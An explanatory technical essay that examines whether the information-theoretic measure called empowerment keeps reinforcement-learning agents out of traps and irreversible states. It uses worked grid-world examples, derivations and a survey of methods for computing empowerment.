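# Empowerment as a safety objective: does keeping options open keep agents out of traps and irreversible states?

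## What empowerment is, and what counts as a trap

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent can influence the future states it will observe. It is high when the agent can reach many distinguishable futures and zero when its actions make no difference. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it as a general drive for animals and robots that have no particular goal. Other researchers have since proposed using it to improve the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. They reason that a crash or a dead end leaves an agent with few or no options, so an agent that keeps its options open should avoid both.

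Whether that works depends on what one means by a dead end, and the word covers two different things.

### One-way moves

The usual model of an agent choosing actions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A policy is a rule for picking the action in each state. For a robot arm at a table, the state might record the positions of the arm and the objects, the actions would be motor commands, and the reward might be 1 when the cup is in the right place and 0 otherwise.

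A transition from state s to state s′ is irreversible when no policy takes the agent from s′ back to s. Whether a transition is irreversible therefore depends on the agent as well as the world. Dai (2023), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a dropped glass. Under classical physics, the glass could be put back together with enough work, but an agent with only some glue cannot do it.

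*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) pairs simulated robot tasks that differ only in whether a failure can be undone. In one task, an arm moves an object around a tabletop and can't retrieve it if it goes over the edge. The other task adds a shelf just below the edge, where the arm can pick the object up again. The object goes over equally often in both. The arm learned without anyone resetting the scene between attempts. Without the shelf, the share of runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95% as the goals moved closer to the edge. With the shelf, it stayed at zero. The paper's other tasks include a motor that burns out past its limits, loose grains that scatter too far to gather, and a carton that the robot tapes shut before the contents are in.

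All of those are worth avoiding, but many irreversible transitions are harmless. Nobody can undo eating a meal or graduating from university, and few people mind. Dai gives the example of adding cream to coffee, which no one can take out again but which the drinker wanted there. A rule against all irreversible transitions would forbid these harmless actions too.

### Traps

The glass and the coffee differ in what the agent loses, and expressing that loss requires the reward. A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach an outcome as good as it could have reached before entering.

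*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the smallest example of a trap. An agent starts in state s₁ and gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to the trap, state s₂, where it stays and gets a reward of 0 at every step whatever it does. Kosoy's formal criterion uses regret, the gap between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. In s₂ this gap grows by 1 at every step forever, whereas after an ordinary mistake it stops growing once the agent has recovered.

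The value g(s) is the highest long-run average reward that any policy can obtain starting from state s. An agent enters a trap when it moves from s to a state s′ where g(s′) is less than g(s). Dai calls an MDP recoverable when g is the same in every state, that is, when it has no traps.

It follows that entering a trap is always irreversible. Suppose the agent has moved from s to s′ and some policy would take it back to s. Then it can return and carry on as before. The detour takes a finite number of steps, which doesn't affect a long-run average, so g(s′) is at least as large as g(s) and s′ was not a trap. If chance is involved, the policy must eventually return the agent to s with certainty. A state from which the agent returns half the time and otherwise dies is plainly bad, even though return is possible. The argument also depends on using a long-run average, because for an agent with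 a deadline the detour itself may be disastrous.

An irreversible move isn't always a trap, as the coffee example shows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. From the starting state, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Both actions are equally irreversible, but only the second is a trap. The transitions have the same structure in both cases, so the two actions can be distinguished only by their rewards.

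*TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines a trap state as a non-goal state from which every action leads, with probability one, to another trap state. Whether a state is a trap therefore depends on the task, whereas whether a transition is irreversible does not. The paper's example is again a robot that pushes an object off the table. The robot is in a trap if its job was to put the object in a particular place on the table, but the same physical outcome completes the task if its job was to clear the table.

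Traps matter for safety because ordinary learning methods can't reliably avoid them. A learning agent finds out what an action does by taking it. Kosoy points out that algorithms that explore at random, including many with the best theoretical guarantees, eventually fall into every trap they encounter. The guarantees hold only because the proofs assume either that no traps exist or that the agent is reset after each episode. Plaut and colleagues criticize learning theory in general for the same reason, and note that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A cleverer agent would still have this problem. If the effects of a and b are swapped in Kosoy's two-state example, an agent that starts out ignorant must do badly in one of the two versions. Kosoy and Plaut's group both respond by letting the agent ask a more knowledgeable advisor.

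Empowerment offers a warning sign that an agent could compute from the transition rule alone, without an advisor or a reward. The impossibility just described still applies, because the agent has to get the transition rule from somewhere. But an agent may well have a decent model of how its body and surroundings behave long before anyone tells it what is valuable.

### Bits and channels

The definition needs three ideas from information theory, each resting on the one before.

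Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among ten equally likely outcomes has log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. For a random variable Y with probabilities p(y) the formula is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It is the uncertainty about Y before one learns X, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

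$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

If X completely determines Y, the second term is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of Y. If X and Y are independent, the two terms cancel and the mutual information is zero.

Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication. A sender puts a signal X into a channel, perhaps a noisy telephone line, and a receiver gets Y at the other end. The line fixes the probability of each Y given each X, but the sender is free to decide how often to use each signal, and some ways of using a line carry more than others. The capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

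$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's idea was to treat the world as such a channel, with the agent at both ends. The agent "sends" by acting and "receives" by looking at what its sensors report some steps later. Empowerment over a horizon of n steps is the capacity of this channel. For an agent in state s at time t,

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

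Here Aⁿ is the sequence of the agent's next n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is the state it observes after the last of them, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions on action sequences. The 2005 formula leaves the dependence on the starting state implicit, but *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), by the same three researchers, makes it explicit.

The formula takes a maximum over what the agent could do, so empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. The phrase "number of options" can hide this. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) stresses that empowerment is a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not of the policy. By "maximising empowerment", people mean moving to a state that has more of it, since strictly speaking an agent cannot raise the empowerment of a state.

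Randomness does not count toward empowerment either. If every action sends the agent to one of the same thousand rooms at random, its choice of action gives no information about which room it will end up in. The two entropy terms are then equal, so empowerment is zero.

Empowerment also depends on a horizon of n steps, which the designer chooses. The calculation includes only what the agent can bring about within those steps, so Klyubin and colleagues (2008) describe n as the measure's foresight.

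Researchers also differ over what to use as the channel's input. The original version uses a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance and carries out without reacting to what it observes. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that react to what happens, which is closer to what a trained agent can do. The choice makes little difference in a world without chance, because an agent that can predict everything gains nothing by observing.

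When each action sequence has exactly one result, the second entropy term is zero, so empowerment is the maximum entropy of the final state. That entropy is highest when the agent makes every reachable final state equally likely. Empowerment then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Noise requires an iterative algorithm and continuous states require approximations, but counting states is enough for the examples that made the idea known.

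### A box on a grid

The first example in the 2005 paper is an infinite square grid. At each step, the agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach every cell within n moves of its start. There are 4k cells exactly k moves away for each k from 1 to n, so the total, including the starting cell, is 2n² + 2n + 1. This gives 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. The agent's 5-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits. It depends on the number of reachable cells rather than the 3,125 possible five-action sequences, because many sequences end in the same cell.

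Empowerment depends on which actions the agent has. In Klyubin and colleagues' grid, an agent in a central cell can move to four neighbouring cells or stay put, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Belikov's tutorial uses a similar grid without the option of staying put, which gives 2 bits.

Next they put a one-cell box on the grid and calculated 5-step empowerment for every starting cell around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position.

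| | Agent senses the box | Agent does not sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

Empowerment falls slightly near a fixed box because the box is an obstacle. An agent standing right beside it can reach 58 cells instead of 61. The agent loses the cell under the box and the two farthest cells in the line behind it, which are out of reach because walking around the box takes two extra steps. Whether the agent can sense the box makes no difference, because the box never moves and its position gives the agent no new information.

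A pushable box has the opposite effect, and a much larger one. The agent still reaches only 61 cells, but it can arrive in the same cell with the box in different places, depending on its route. Each combination of agent position and box position counts as a separate outcome, and an empowerment of 7.79 bits corresponds to about 221 outcomes. An agent that moves to increase its empowerment walks towards the box, although nobody programmed it to seek boxes. For Klyubin and colleagues, the measure's appeal was that the formula stayed the same and only the dynamics of the world changed.

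In the last cell of the table, where the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, the empowerment values are exactly those of the empty grid. Empowerment counts only influence over what the agent observes, so pushing the box makes no difference to it. That may be good enough for a drive meant to keep the agent itself in working order, but it is less reassuring if the box belongs to someone else.

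### From a footnote to a safety proposal

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argued from examples that an agent has reason to seek high empowerment. Players of the board game Othello try to increase their mobility, the number of moves open to them, other things being equal. A person with money can choose among more activities, and a chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates. Seeking such things is a decent rule of thumb for somebody who does not yet know what to do. Klyubin and colleagues summed this up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives a similar example: most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. However, one party often holds money or status at another's expense, which the grid does not show because it has only one agent.

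The 2008 paper sharpens the argument with the example of a pole hinged to the top of a cart, which a controller can push left or right. If the pole is upright, the controller can easily let it drop to the right if asked. If the pole is already lying on the right, the controller cannot raise it again. The upright position is therefore the better place to wait for instructions. This is an argument about irreversibility, although the paper does not use the word, and it supports high empowerment only as a starting point while the goal is unknown. Once there is a goal, maximising empowerment may work against it, and Salge and colleagues concede that an agent doing so will not seek out a goal state whose empowerment is low.

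The 2005 paper brings up death only in passing. In its second example, an agent moves through a ten-by-ten maze, and its empowerment is high roughly where the average distance to all other cells is short. The paper notes that the two measures would differ if there were a predator in the maze, since distances don't account for the danger of being eaten. A footnote explains that empowerment could account for it if we assume that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect. There is then only one distinguishable outcome, and the logarithm of one is zero, so the agent's empowerment drops to zero when it dies.

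The safety proposal developed from this footnote, which states an assumption that whoever writes the model has to put in. Sometimes zero empowerment follows from the dynamics without being assumed. In the 2008 pole example, empowerment over ten actions falls abruptly to zero once the pole leans past a critical angle, because from there the pole comes down whatever the controller does.

In 2013, Salge and colleagues treated vanishing empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death and concluded that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural aversion to dying. They also expected it to discourage a robot from getting stuck. Death does imply zero empowerment, but the equivalence is too strong, at least over a fixed horizon. A passenger strapped into a seat for the next n steps has no influence over where they will be during that time, but is still alive and can move again at step n + 1.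 *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) claims only that empowerment is zero in a terminal state because all actions there are equivalent. It adds that an empowered agent should also avoid courses of action likely to shrink its future options.

*C-STEP* (2026), on safe reinforcement learning for mobile agents, explicitly uses empowerment as a safety measure. It treats a state as safer the larger the volume of other states the agent can reach from it, and multiplies the task reward by this measure. Ji and colleagues, who are more interested in open-ended learning than in safety, list survival among the behaviours that theory had long predicted for empowerment-maximising agents but that researchers had rarely produced in experiments.

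An agent that prefers high empowerment has a reason to avoid Kosoy's s₂, because nothing it does there changes anything, so its empowerment is zero. But s₂ is a trap because of its reward, and the formula for empowerment contains no reward. Dai's definition also allows a trap to be a whole region of the state space, with many states and plenty of moves between them, all of it worse than what the agent left behind. An agent could have high empowerment in such a trap, so high empowerment does not guarantee safety.

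## What follows from the definition: which traps an empowerment maximiser avoids

In state s₁ of Kosoy's two-state example, the agent's two actions have different results, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, compared with zero in the trap, s₂. An agent that picks the action leading to the state with more empowerment therefore takes action a at every step and never enters the trap.

The same reasoning works in any deterministic world with finitely many states. A state with no exits has zero empowerment at every horizon because the agent can only stay there. A state above the pit also has zero empowerment if the agent slides down whatever it does. A state from which the agent can bring about two observably different futures has at least 1 bit of empowerment, so the agent will move to such a state, or stay in one, if it can.

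Empowerment requires countable states, or at least some noise in the outcomes. In a continuous world without noise, even a tiny difference in action produces a perfectly distinguishable difference in the result, so empowerment is infinite wherever the agent has any control. *C-STEP* therefore measures the volume of the reachable set.

Even in the favourable case, the agent keeps no safety margin. If an agent with a five-step horizon stands right beside a one-cell pit on the open grid, it can still reach 59 outcomes instead of 61. It loses only the two farthest cells behind the pit, and the pit itself counts as a reachable outcome. Its empowerment drops from 5.93 bits to 5.88. An empowerment maximiser will therefore readily walk along the edge of a pit, which is safe only if it never slips.

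### Traps that close after the horizon

Suppose a robot with a five-step horizon is in a large hall whose floor will give way at step 20. The only door is ten steps away, so the robot has to set off by step 10. At step 10, its empowerment is still the full 5.93 bits, because it measures only what the robot can bring about by step 15, when the floor still holds. Its empowerment first drops at step 15, when the robot has five steps left and needs ten to reach the door.

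So the horizon has to stretch from the last moment at which the agent can still leave to the moment the trap closes; a shorter one reveals the trap too late. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues describe the horizon as a local "cone of view" and note that the world beyond it can change drastically without affecting empowerment. They suspect that empowerment matches central position, as it does in the maze, only where the world is fairly uniform, and a trap breaks that uniformity.

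Lengthening the horizon can also erase differences in empowerment between safe states. In a maze of 100 connected cells, an agent with a 100-step horizon can reach every cell from any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits, everywhere. It would still avoid a pit, where its empowerment would be zero, but it has no reason to prefer one cell of the maze over another.

### One-way doors

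Imagine a small room with 4 positions and a large room with 16. Within each room, the agent can stay put or move to any other position in one step. A one-way door leads from one position in the small room into the large room.

With a horizon of one step, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment in most of the small room. In the doorway it has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, because it can also go through. In the large room it has 4 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment walks to the doorway and goes through, and it can never return. If its job was to water the plants in the small room, it has entered a trap even though its empowerment has increased.

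With a horizon of two steps, the same agent instead stands in the doorway indefinitely. From there it can now reach all 4 positions in the small room and all 16 in the large one, which gives log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Going through to the large room would reduce this to 4 bits.

In a finite world without chance, where the agent can always wait and the horizon is long enough to cover every state it could ever reach, every irreversible step lowers empowerment. Any state the agent can reach after such a step was also reachable before it, by taking the step, but the agent can no longer get back to the state it left. A reversible step leaves the set of reachable states unchanged, and so leaves empowerment unchanged too.

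That is the strongest version of the claim that empowerment protects against irreversibility. But an agent with a horizon that long would refuse even harmless irreversible steps, such as putting cream in coffee, and would be indifferent among all reversible ones. Real agents have far shorter horizons, so the one-step case describes them better. They go through the one-way door if they would have more options on the other side.

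*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) works through a similar choice using a different measure, an agent's power to achieve its future goals. The agent picks one of two rooms and cannot leave it. It has more power in the room with two positions where it can rest than in the room with only one. The measure ranks these irreversible choices only by how much freedom remains inside each room.

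### Gambling on the pit

When actions have uncertain results, "go where empowerment is higher" needs a more exact meaning. Salge and colleagues take the most straightforward option, which is to average the empowerment of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(S') \mid a] = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,\mathcal{E}(s')$$

Suppose an agent can stay where it is, with 13 reachable states, or jump across a gap. If the jump succeeds, it lands where it can reach 25 states. If it fails, which happens with probability p, it falls into a pit with no exits. (On the open grid, 13 and 25 are the numbers of cells within two and three moves.) Staying is worth log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Landing safely is worth log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, and the pit is worth nothing. The agent jumps if

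$$(1-p)\times 4.64 + p\times 0 > 3.70$$

which means

$$p < 1 - \frac{3.70}{4.64} \approx 0.20$$

So the agent accepts up to about a 20% chance of permanent helplessness to roughly double its options. Under the definition, a pit has zero empowerment, which is only 3.70 bits worse than staying, not infinitely worse.

The logarithm does make the agent more careful. If it maximised the expected number of reachable states instead, it would accept a risk of up to 50%. The tolerance also shrinks as the agent gains options. An agent with 1,000 options would accept about a 9% risk to double them, and an agent with a million would accept just under 5%. An agent with only two options would accept a 78% chance of falling into the pit for a chance at 25 options.

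A designer could instead rank actions by their worst possible outcome. The agent would then refuse the jump, but it would also refuse any action with a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall if it had an alternative that carried no such risk.

### Climbing step by step or adding up

So far the agent has been greedy: at each step it picks the action whose next state has the highest expected empowerment. It can also plan for the long run, treating empowerment as a reward and maximising its discounted sum,

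$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}(s_t)\right]$$

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count a little less. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, define an empowerment-maximising policy this way. Salge and colleagues warn that the two can come apart, because following the steepest local increase in empowerment need not maximise any total over time.

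A greedy agent gets stuck at local maxima of empowerment, while an agent that maximises the discounted sum of future empowerment can leave them. Suppose an agent has 2 bits of empowerment where it stands, and a hall with 4 bits lies beyond three steps of corridor with 1 bit each. The greedy agent stays put. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is 20 for staying and about 32 for going, so an agent that maximises the sum goes to the hall.

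Summing empowerment over time has a larger benefit for traps, because the sum includes steps beyond the empowerment horizon. In the hall with the collapsing floor, with γ = 0.99, staying gives 5.93 bits for fifteen steps and nothing afterwards, a discounted total of about 83 bits. If the robot could have 4 bits outside, the total for leaving would be more than 360. The robot therefore gets out in time, even though each term in the sum still covers only five steps, but it needs a model that predicts the collapse twenty steps ahead.

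Adding up empowerment over future steps doesn't change the agent's choice in a single gamble. It multiplies both sides of the inequality above by the same factor, so the agent still accepts a 20% risk. Adding up does help when the gamble repeats. Suppose the ground with 4.64 bits is icy, and the agent might slide into the pit at every step it spends there. (The 4.64 bits already include the effect of the ice.) A greedy agent compares only the next step with the safe ground at 3.70 bits, so it stays on the ice even if the risk is 20% per step. After ten steps, it has an 11% chance of still being out of the pit. An agent that adds up with γ = 0.99 leaves the ice if the risk exceeds about 0.26% per step. It still accepts risks below that, and small risks compound. Shaik and Venkataraman write the chance of survival as a product of one factor per step. If the risk per step never falls below some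 fixed positive level, that product goes to zero.

All of this assumes that the agent values the options it has, but most current methods that train agents on information measures don't reward that. Ji, Levine and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, the quantity defined here, from effective empowerment, the influence that an agent's policy actually exerts on where it ends up. In their example, a hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails lead down, while one who maximises effective empowerment walks down the trails, taking a different one each time.

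An agent that can reach 13 safe cells and one pit has 14 distinguishable outcomes. It maximises its effective empowerment by making all 14 equally likely, so it ends up in the pit in one of every 14 runs on average. The argument that empowerment keeps agents out of traps therefore applies only to potential empowerment.

### Options that are worth nothing

An empowerment maximiser would enter a cell and let the door lock behind it if the cell had a keypad whose display showed the last three digits pressed, even if the keypad wasn't connected to anything else. With three presses the agent can produce any of 1,000 displays, so its three-step empowerment in the cell is 9.97 bits. On open ground it can reach 25 positions in three steps, so its empowerment there is only 4.64 bits.

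Belikov's tutorial describes the same failure. An agent may keep flipping a switch with many settings, or fill a notebook with random symbols, because both are easy to control. Belikov doubts that the agent's designer can solve this within the objective and suggests changing the environment instead, by giving the agent a limited energy supply and making its actions unreliable when the supply runs low. The agent would then have to leave its switch from time to time to recharge, which it could do in an open room but not in the locked cell.

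A reasonable reply to the keypad example is that options are worth keeping while the goal is unknown. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this. In worlds with finitely many states, the empowerment of a state sets a lower bound on how well an agent there can adapt to a task it learns about only afterwards. But the proof assumes an isotropic reward distribution, which means roughly that no direction of reward is more likely than any other before the task arrives. Under that assumption, having the keypad's display read 407 is as likely to be valuable as being outdoors. They also prove that, without the assumption, a highly empowered state can allow no adaptation. In continuous worlds, empowerment can even grow without limit while the benefit shrinks towards zero.

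The assumption fails where safety matters, because designers know in advance that some outcomes are far more important than others, and most of the states an agent could distinguish matter to no one. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, quotes a related result from active inference, a theory in which agents choose actions that should bring about the observations they prefer. The result is that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all courses of action are equally risky. Risk here is the distance between the observations an agent expects and the ones it prefers, and an agent that maximises empowerment has no preferred observations from which to measure that distance.

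### What the sensors leave out

As with the box that the agent could push but not sense, a loss that the sensors don't register doesn't lower empowerment. If a cleaning robot observes only its position, it can tear off its brush on a doorstep and drive on with exactly the empowerment it had before. It can no longer clean, so it is in a trap with respect to its job.

An agent that senses too little of its present state makes the opposite error and scores a safe state as if it were a trap. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, consider an agent on an infinite grid that can move in four directions. It has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is. If it doesn't, it cannot predict what coordinates any move will produce, so it calculates its empowerment as zero, the same as at the bottom of a pit, even though it is perfectly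 safe.

Sensing too much is also a problem. If the agent's observations include a log of its own past actions, every sequence of actions leads to a different observation. With five actions and five steps, there are 3,125 outcomes, or 11.61 bits, in every state. Salge and colleagues raise this case because the agent then has no reason to prefer one state to another. The log also hides traps, because the agent still has 11.61 bits of empowerment in the pit for as long as the log keeps running. One can assume that a dead agent's actions all have the same effect, but an agent that survives the fall still has its log. Whether a dead end has zero empowerment therefore depends on what the designer includes in the observations.

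### Noise and feedback

Noise lowers empowerment because it weakens the link between what the agent does and what it later observes. An agent with two actions, left and right, has 1 bit of empowerment if they always work. Its empowerment falls to half a bit if each action has the opposite effect 11% of the time, and to zero if this happens 50% of the time.

The usual definition exaggerates the loss because it is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its actions in advance. Suppose a button toggles a light but works only half the time. The light is off, and the agent has ten steps. If it has to commit in advance, it can leave the button alone, which keeps the light off, or press it one or more times, which leaves the light equally likely to be on or off. The capacity of that channel is only 0.32 bits. But an agent that can see the light can press until it comes on and then stop. This fails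 only about one time in a thousand, so the agent's empowerment is more than 0.99 bits.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) proves that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can improve on the best control without observation by at most one bit.

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a grid world where the agent's preferred place depends on whether it maximises open-loop or closed-loop empowerment. A narrow corridor leads to an open square laid out like a chessboard. On cells of one colour the agent may only move left or right, and on the other colour only up or down. Any other action sends it to a corner from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Valid moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe its position soon loses track of which colour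 it is on and makes an invalid move. Open-loop empowerment in the square is therefore low, and falls as the action sequences get longer, so an agent maximising it prefers to stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely, and Gregor and colleagues trained one that did.

In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but the chessboard is a clear exception. The open-loop agent's error makes it more cautious there, but only because the corridor happens to be harmless. The same error could lead an agent to prefer a quiet, locked cell to a busy street it could handle.

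When an agent reacts to what it observes, its actions can match the world without having influenced it. In Belikov's example, a dealer stacks random cards on a table while a robot waves left for red and right for black. The robot's actions can all be read off the stack afterwards, so the mutual information between actions and cards is high, even though the robot had no effect on the cards. Capdepuy's closed-loop version of empowerment replaces mutual information with directed information, which counts only the information that flows from actions to observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts this version as its starting point.

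### Steering clear of the unpredictable

If some parts of the world are noisier than others, an empowerment maximiser prefers the quieter ones. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, asked whether this would make an agent avoid other agents it can't predict. Their earlier method for continuous worlds assumed the same noise in every state, so they could not use it to test this. Their new method estimated the noise separately for each state from simulated outcomes.

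Two round agents moved on a flat plane, with the second initially heading towards the first. The first accelerated constantly and could only steer, by up to 45 degrees to either side at each step. To compute its four-step empowerment, the researchers simulated all 625 four-step sequences of five possible steering angles ten times each and recorded the agent's final position and speed. The agent steered greedily, always choosing the angle that led to the most empowered next state.

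Only three of the plotted trajectories ended in a collision when the other agent steered at random, but most did when it moved in a straight line, which the first agent could predict.

So the agent was avoiding unpredictability, and it avoided collisions only when they were unpredictable. In some positions a collision even helped, because the two agents rebounded elastically and the push let the first agent reach places it couldn't have reached under its own power. Empowerment was therefore higher in some areas where the agents already overlapped deeply at the start.

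Salge and colleagues say that an algorithm designed to avoid obstacles would do so better than an empowerment maximiser. They also point out that a collision that broke the agent's motors would reduce its empowerment, so a designer could get strict avoidance by making the agent's model predict this damage. The designer would then have built the safety into the model by hand.

This protection also weakens as the agent learns. Salge and colleagues observed in 2014 that an agent with a poor model cannot tell an unexplored place from a noisy one. It avoids both, which is sensible if the unexplored place may contain a trap. Once it can predict what happens there, it loses that reason for caution, whether or not the place is safe.

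### When the argument is valid

An agent that maximises empowerment will stay out of a trap if all of these conditions hold:

1. Every state in the trap has less empowerment than the states the agent could keep to outside. The trap has to be poor in options as well as in reward.
2. The agent's observations include whatever it loses control of in the trap, and they don't include a log of its own actions.
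3. The horizon, or the time span over which the agent adds up empowerment, stretches from its last chance to turn back to the moment the trap closes.
4. The agent's model predicts the trap correctly before the agent falls in.
5. The agent has some course of action that keeps it out with certainty, and no gamble offers enough extra empowerment to outweigh the risk.
6. The agent maximises potential empowerment, and nothing else in its objective outweighs it.

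Under these conditions, any plan that enters the trap scores lower than one that stays out, so an empowerment maximiser avoids the trap. The conditions fit a fall into a pit or a robot wedged under a sofa quite well. They don't fit the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where the two outcomes differ only in reward and so have the same empowerment.

The object at the edge of the table is an intermediate case. If the robot arm observes the object, its empowerment drops sharply when the object falls off, so it has a good reason to keep the object on the table. It has the same reason even when its job is to clear the table.

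## How empowerment is computed and estimated

Applying the conditions above requires a value for empowerment. The five main ways to calculate it range from exact arithmetic in toy worlds to neural networks that learn from images. For an agent meant to avoid traps, the direction of an error matters as much as its size, because underestimating a safe state's empowerment can make the agent leave it, while overestimating a trap's can lead the agent in.

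### Exact calculation in small worlds

If there are finitely many states and the agent knows every transition probability, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives its empowerment to any precision. The hard part of the definition is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results stand out. In each round, it gives action a the score

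$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{p(s' \mid s)}$$

where p(s′ | s) is the overall probability of ending up in s′ under the current mix of actions. The score is high when a leads to outcomes that are otherwise rare. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The average score is the mutual information for the current mix.

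Suppose the agent has one step to act on the light with the unreliable button. It can wait, which leaves the light off, or press the button, which turns the light on half the time.

| Round | Share of presses | Score of waiting | Score of pressing | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 46.4% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
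| Limit | 40% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

Pressing loses probability because it often has the same result as waiting. The two actions' scores converge to the same value, at which point no further shift helps. The highest score in any round is an upper bound on the capacity, so the first row already places the capacity between 0.311 and 0.415 bits. Methods that learn from data do not guarantee both a lower and an upper bound.

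For longer horizons, the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a single action, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the horizon. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the complexity as O(N^K S²) for N actions, a horizon of K steps and S states. With five actions, five steps and 400 states, that is about 500 million operations. If the state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, which makes the calculation infeasible.

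*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) calculates empowerment exactly for agents that see only part of their surroundings and hold beliefs about the rest. It points out that the calculation for each state needs no values from neighbouring states. An error in one state therefore doesn't spread to others, as it can when an agent learns long-run values. But each extra step of lookahead multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions.

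Letting the agent react to what it sees makes the search larger still. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment over all policies that can respond to the history so far. With two actions and two possible observations after each, there are 8 three-step action sequences but 128 deterministic three-step policies. This definition removes the open-loop error that kept an agent off the chessboard.

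Skipping the maximisation and assuming that the agent picks all sequences equally often can underestimate empowerment, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) show in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. If 99 of 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another, the agent can choose between two states, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but this shortcut gives about 0.08 bits.

In their other example, many action sequences from one state lead to a trap, an absorbing state that the agent can always avoid. The starting state's empowerment is 1 bit for every horizon from one step to five. The shortcut gives 1 bit for one step but only 0.19 bits for five, because most randomly chosen sequences of that length end in the trap. The shortcut therefore underestimates empowerment near traps, since it rates the state as if the agent chose its actions at random.

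### Sampling outcomes from a model

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the sum over states becomes an integral that usually has no formula. Jung and colleagues estimate it by sampling. For each action sequence, a model of the dynamics predicts a bell-shaped distribution of final states. The program draws 200 final states from each distribution and divides each state's likelihood under its own sequence by its likelihood under the current mix of sequences. For each sequence, the average logarithm of these ratios replaces d(a), and the rest of Blahut–Arimoto stays the same.

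The program evaluates every sample under every sequence, so the number of evaluations per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Five actions over three steps give 125 sequences and about 3 million evaluations per round. Jung and colleagues allow up to 150 rounds, and the agent repeats the calculation for every next state it considers. Extending the horizon to five steps would multiply the evaluations by 625. Jung and colleagues instead hold each action constant for several simulation steps, so the agent can look further ahead, but with cruder plans.

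The designer also has to choose how much noise to add. If there is too little, nearly every action sequence has a distinct result, so every state in which the agent can still move scores close to the maximum. Too much noise makes the results of different sequences hard to tell apart. In both cases, a state on the way to a trap scores about the same as other states. Jung and colleagues found suitable amounts by trial and error, separately for each task.

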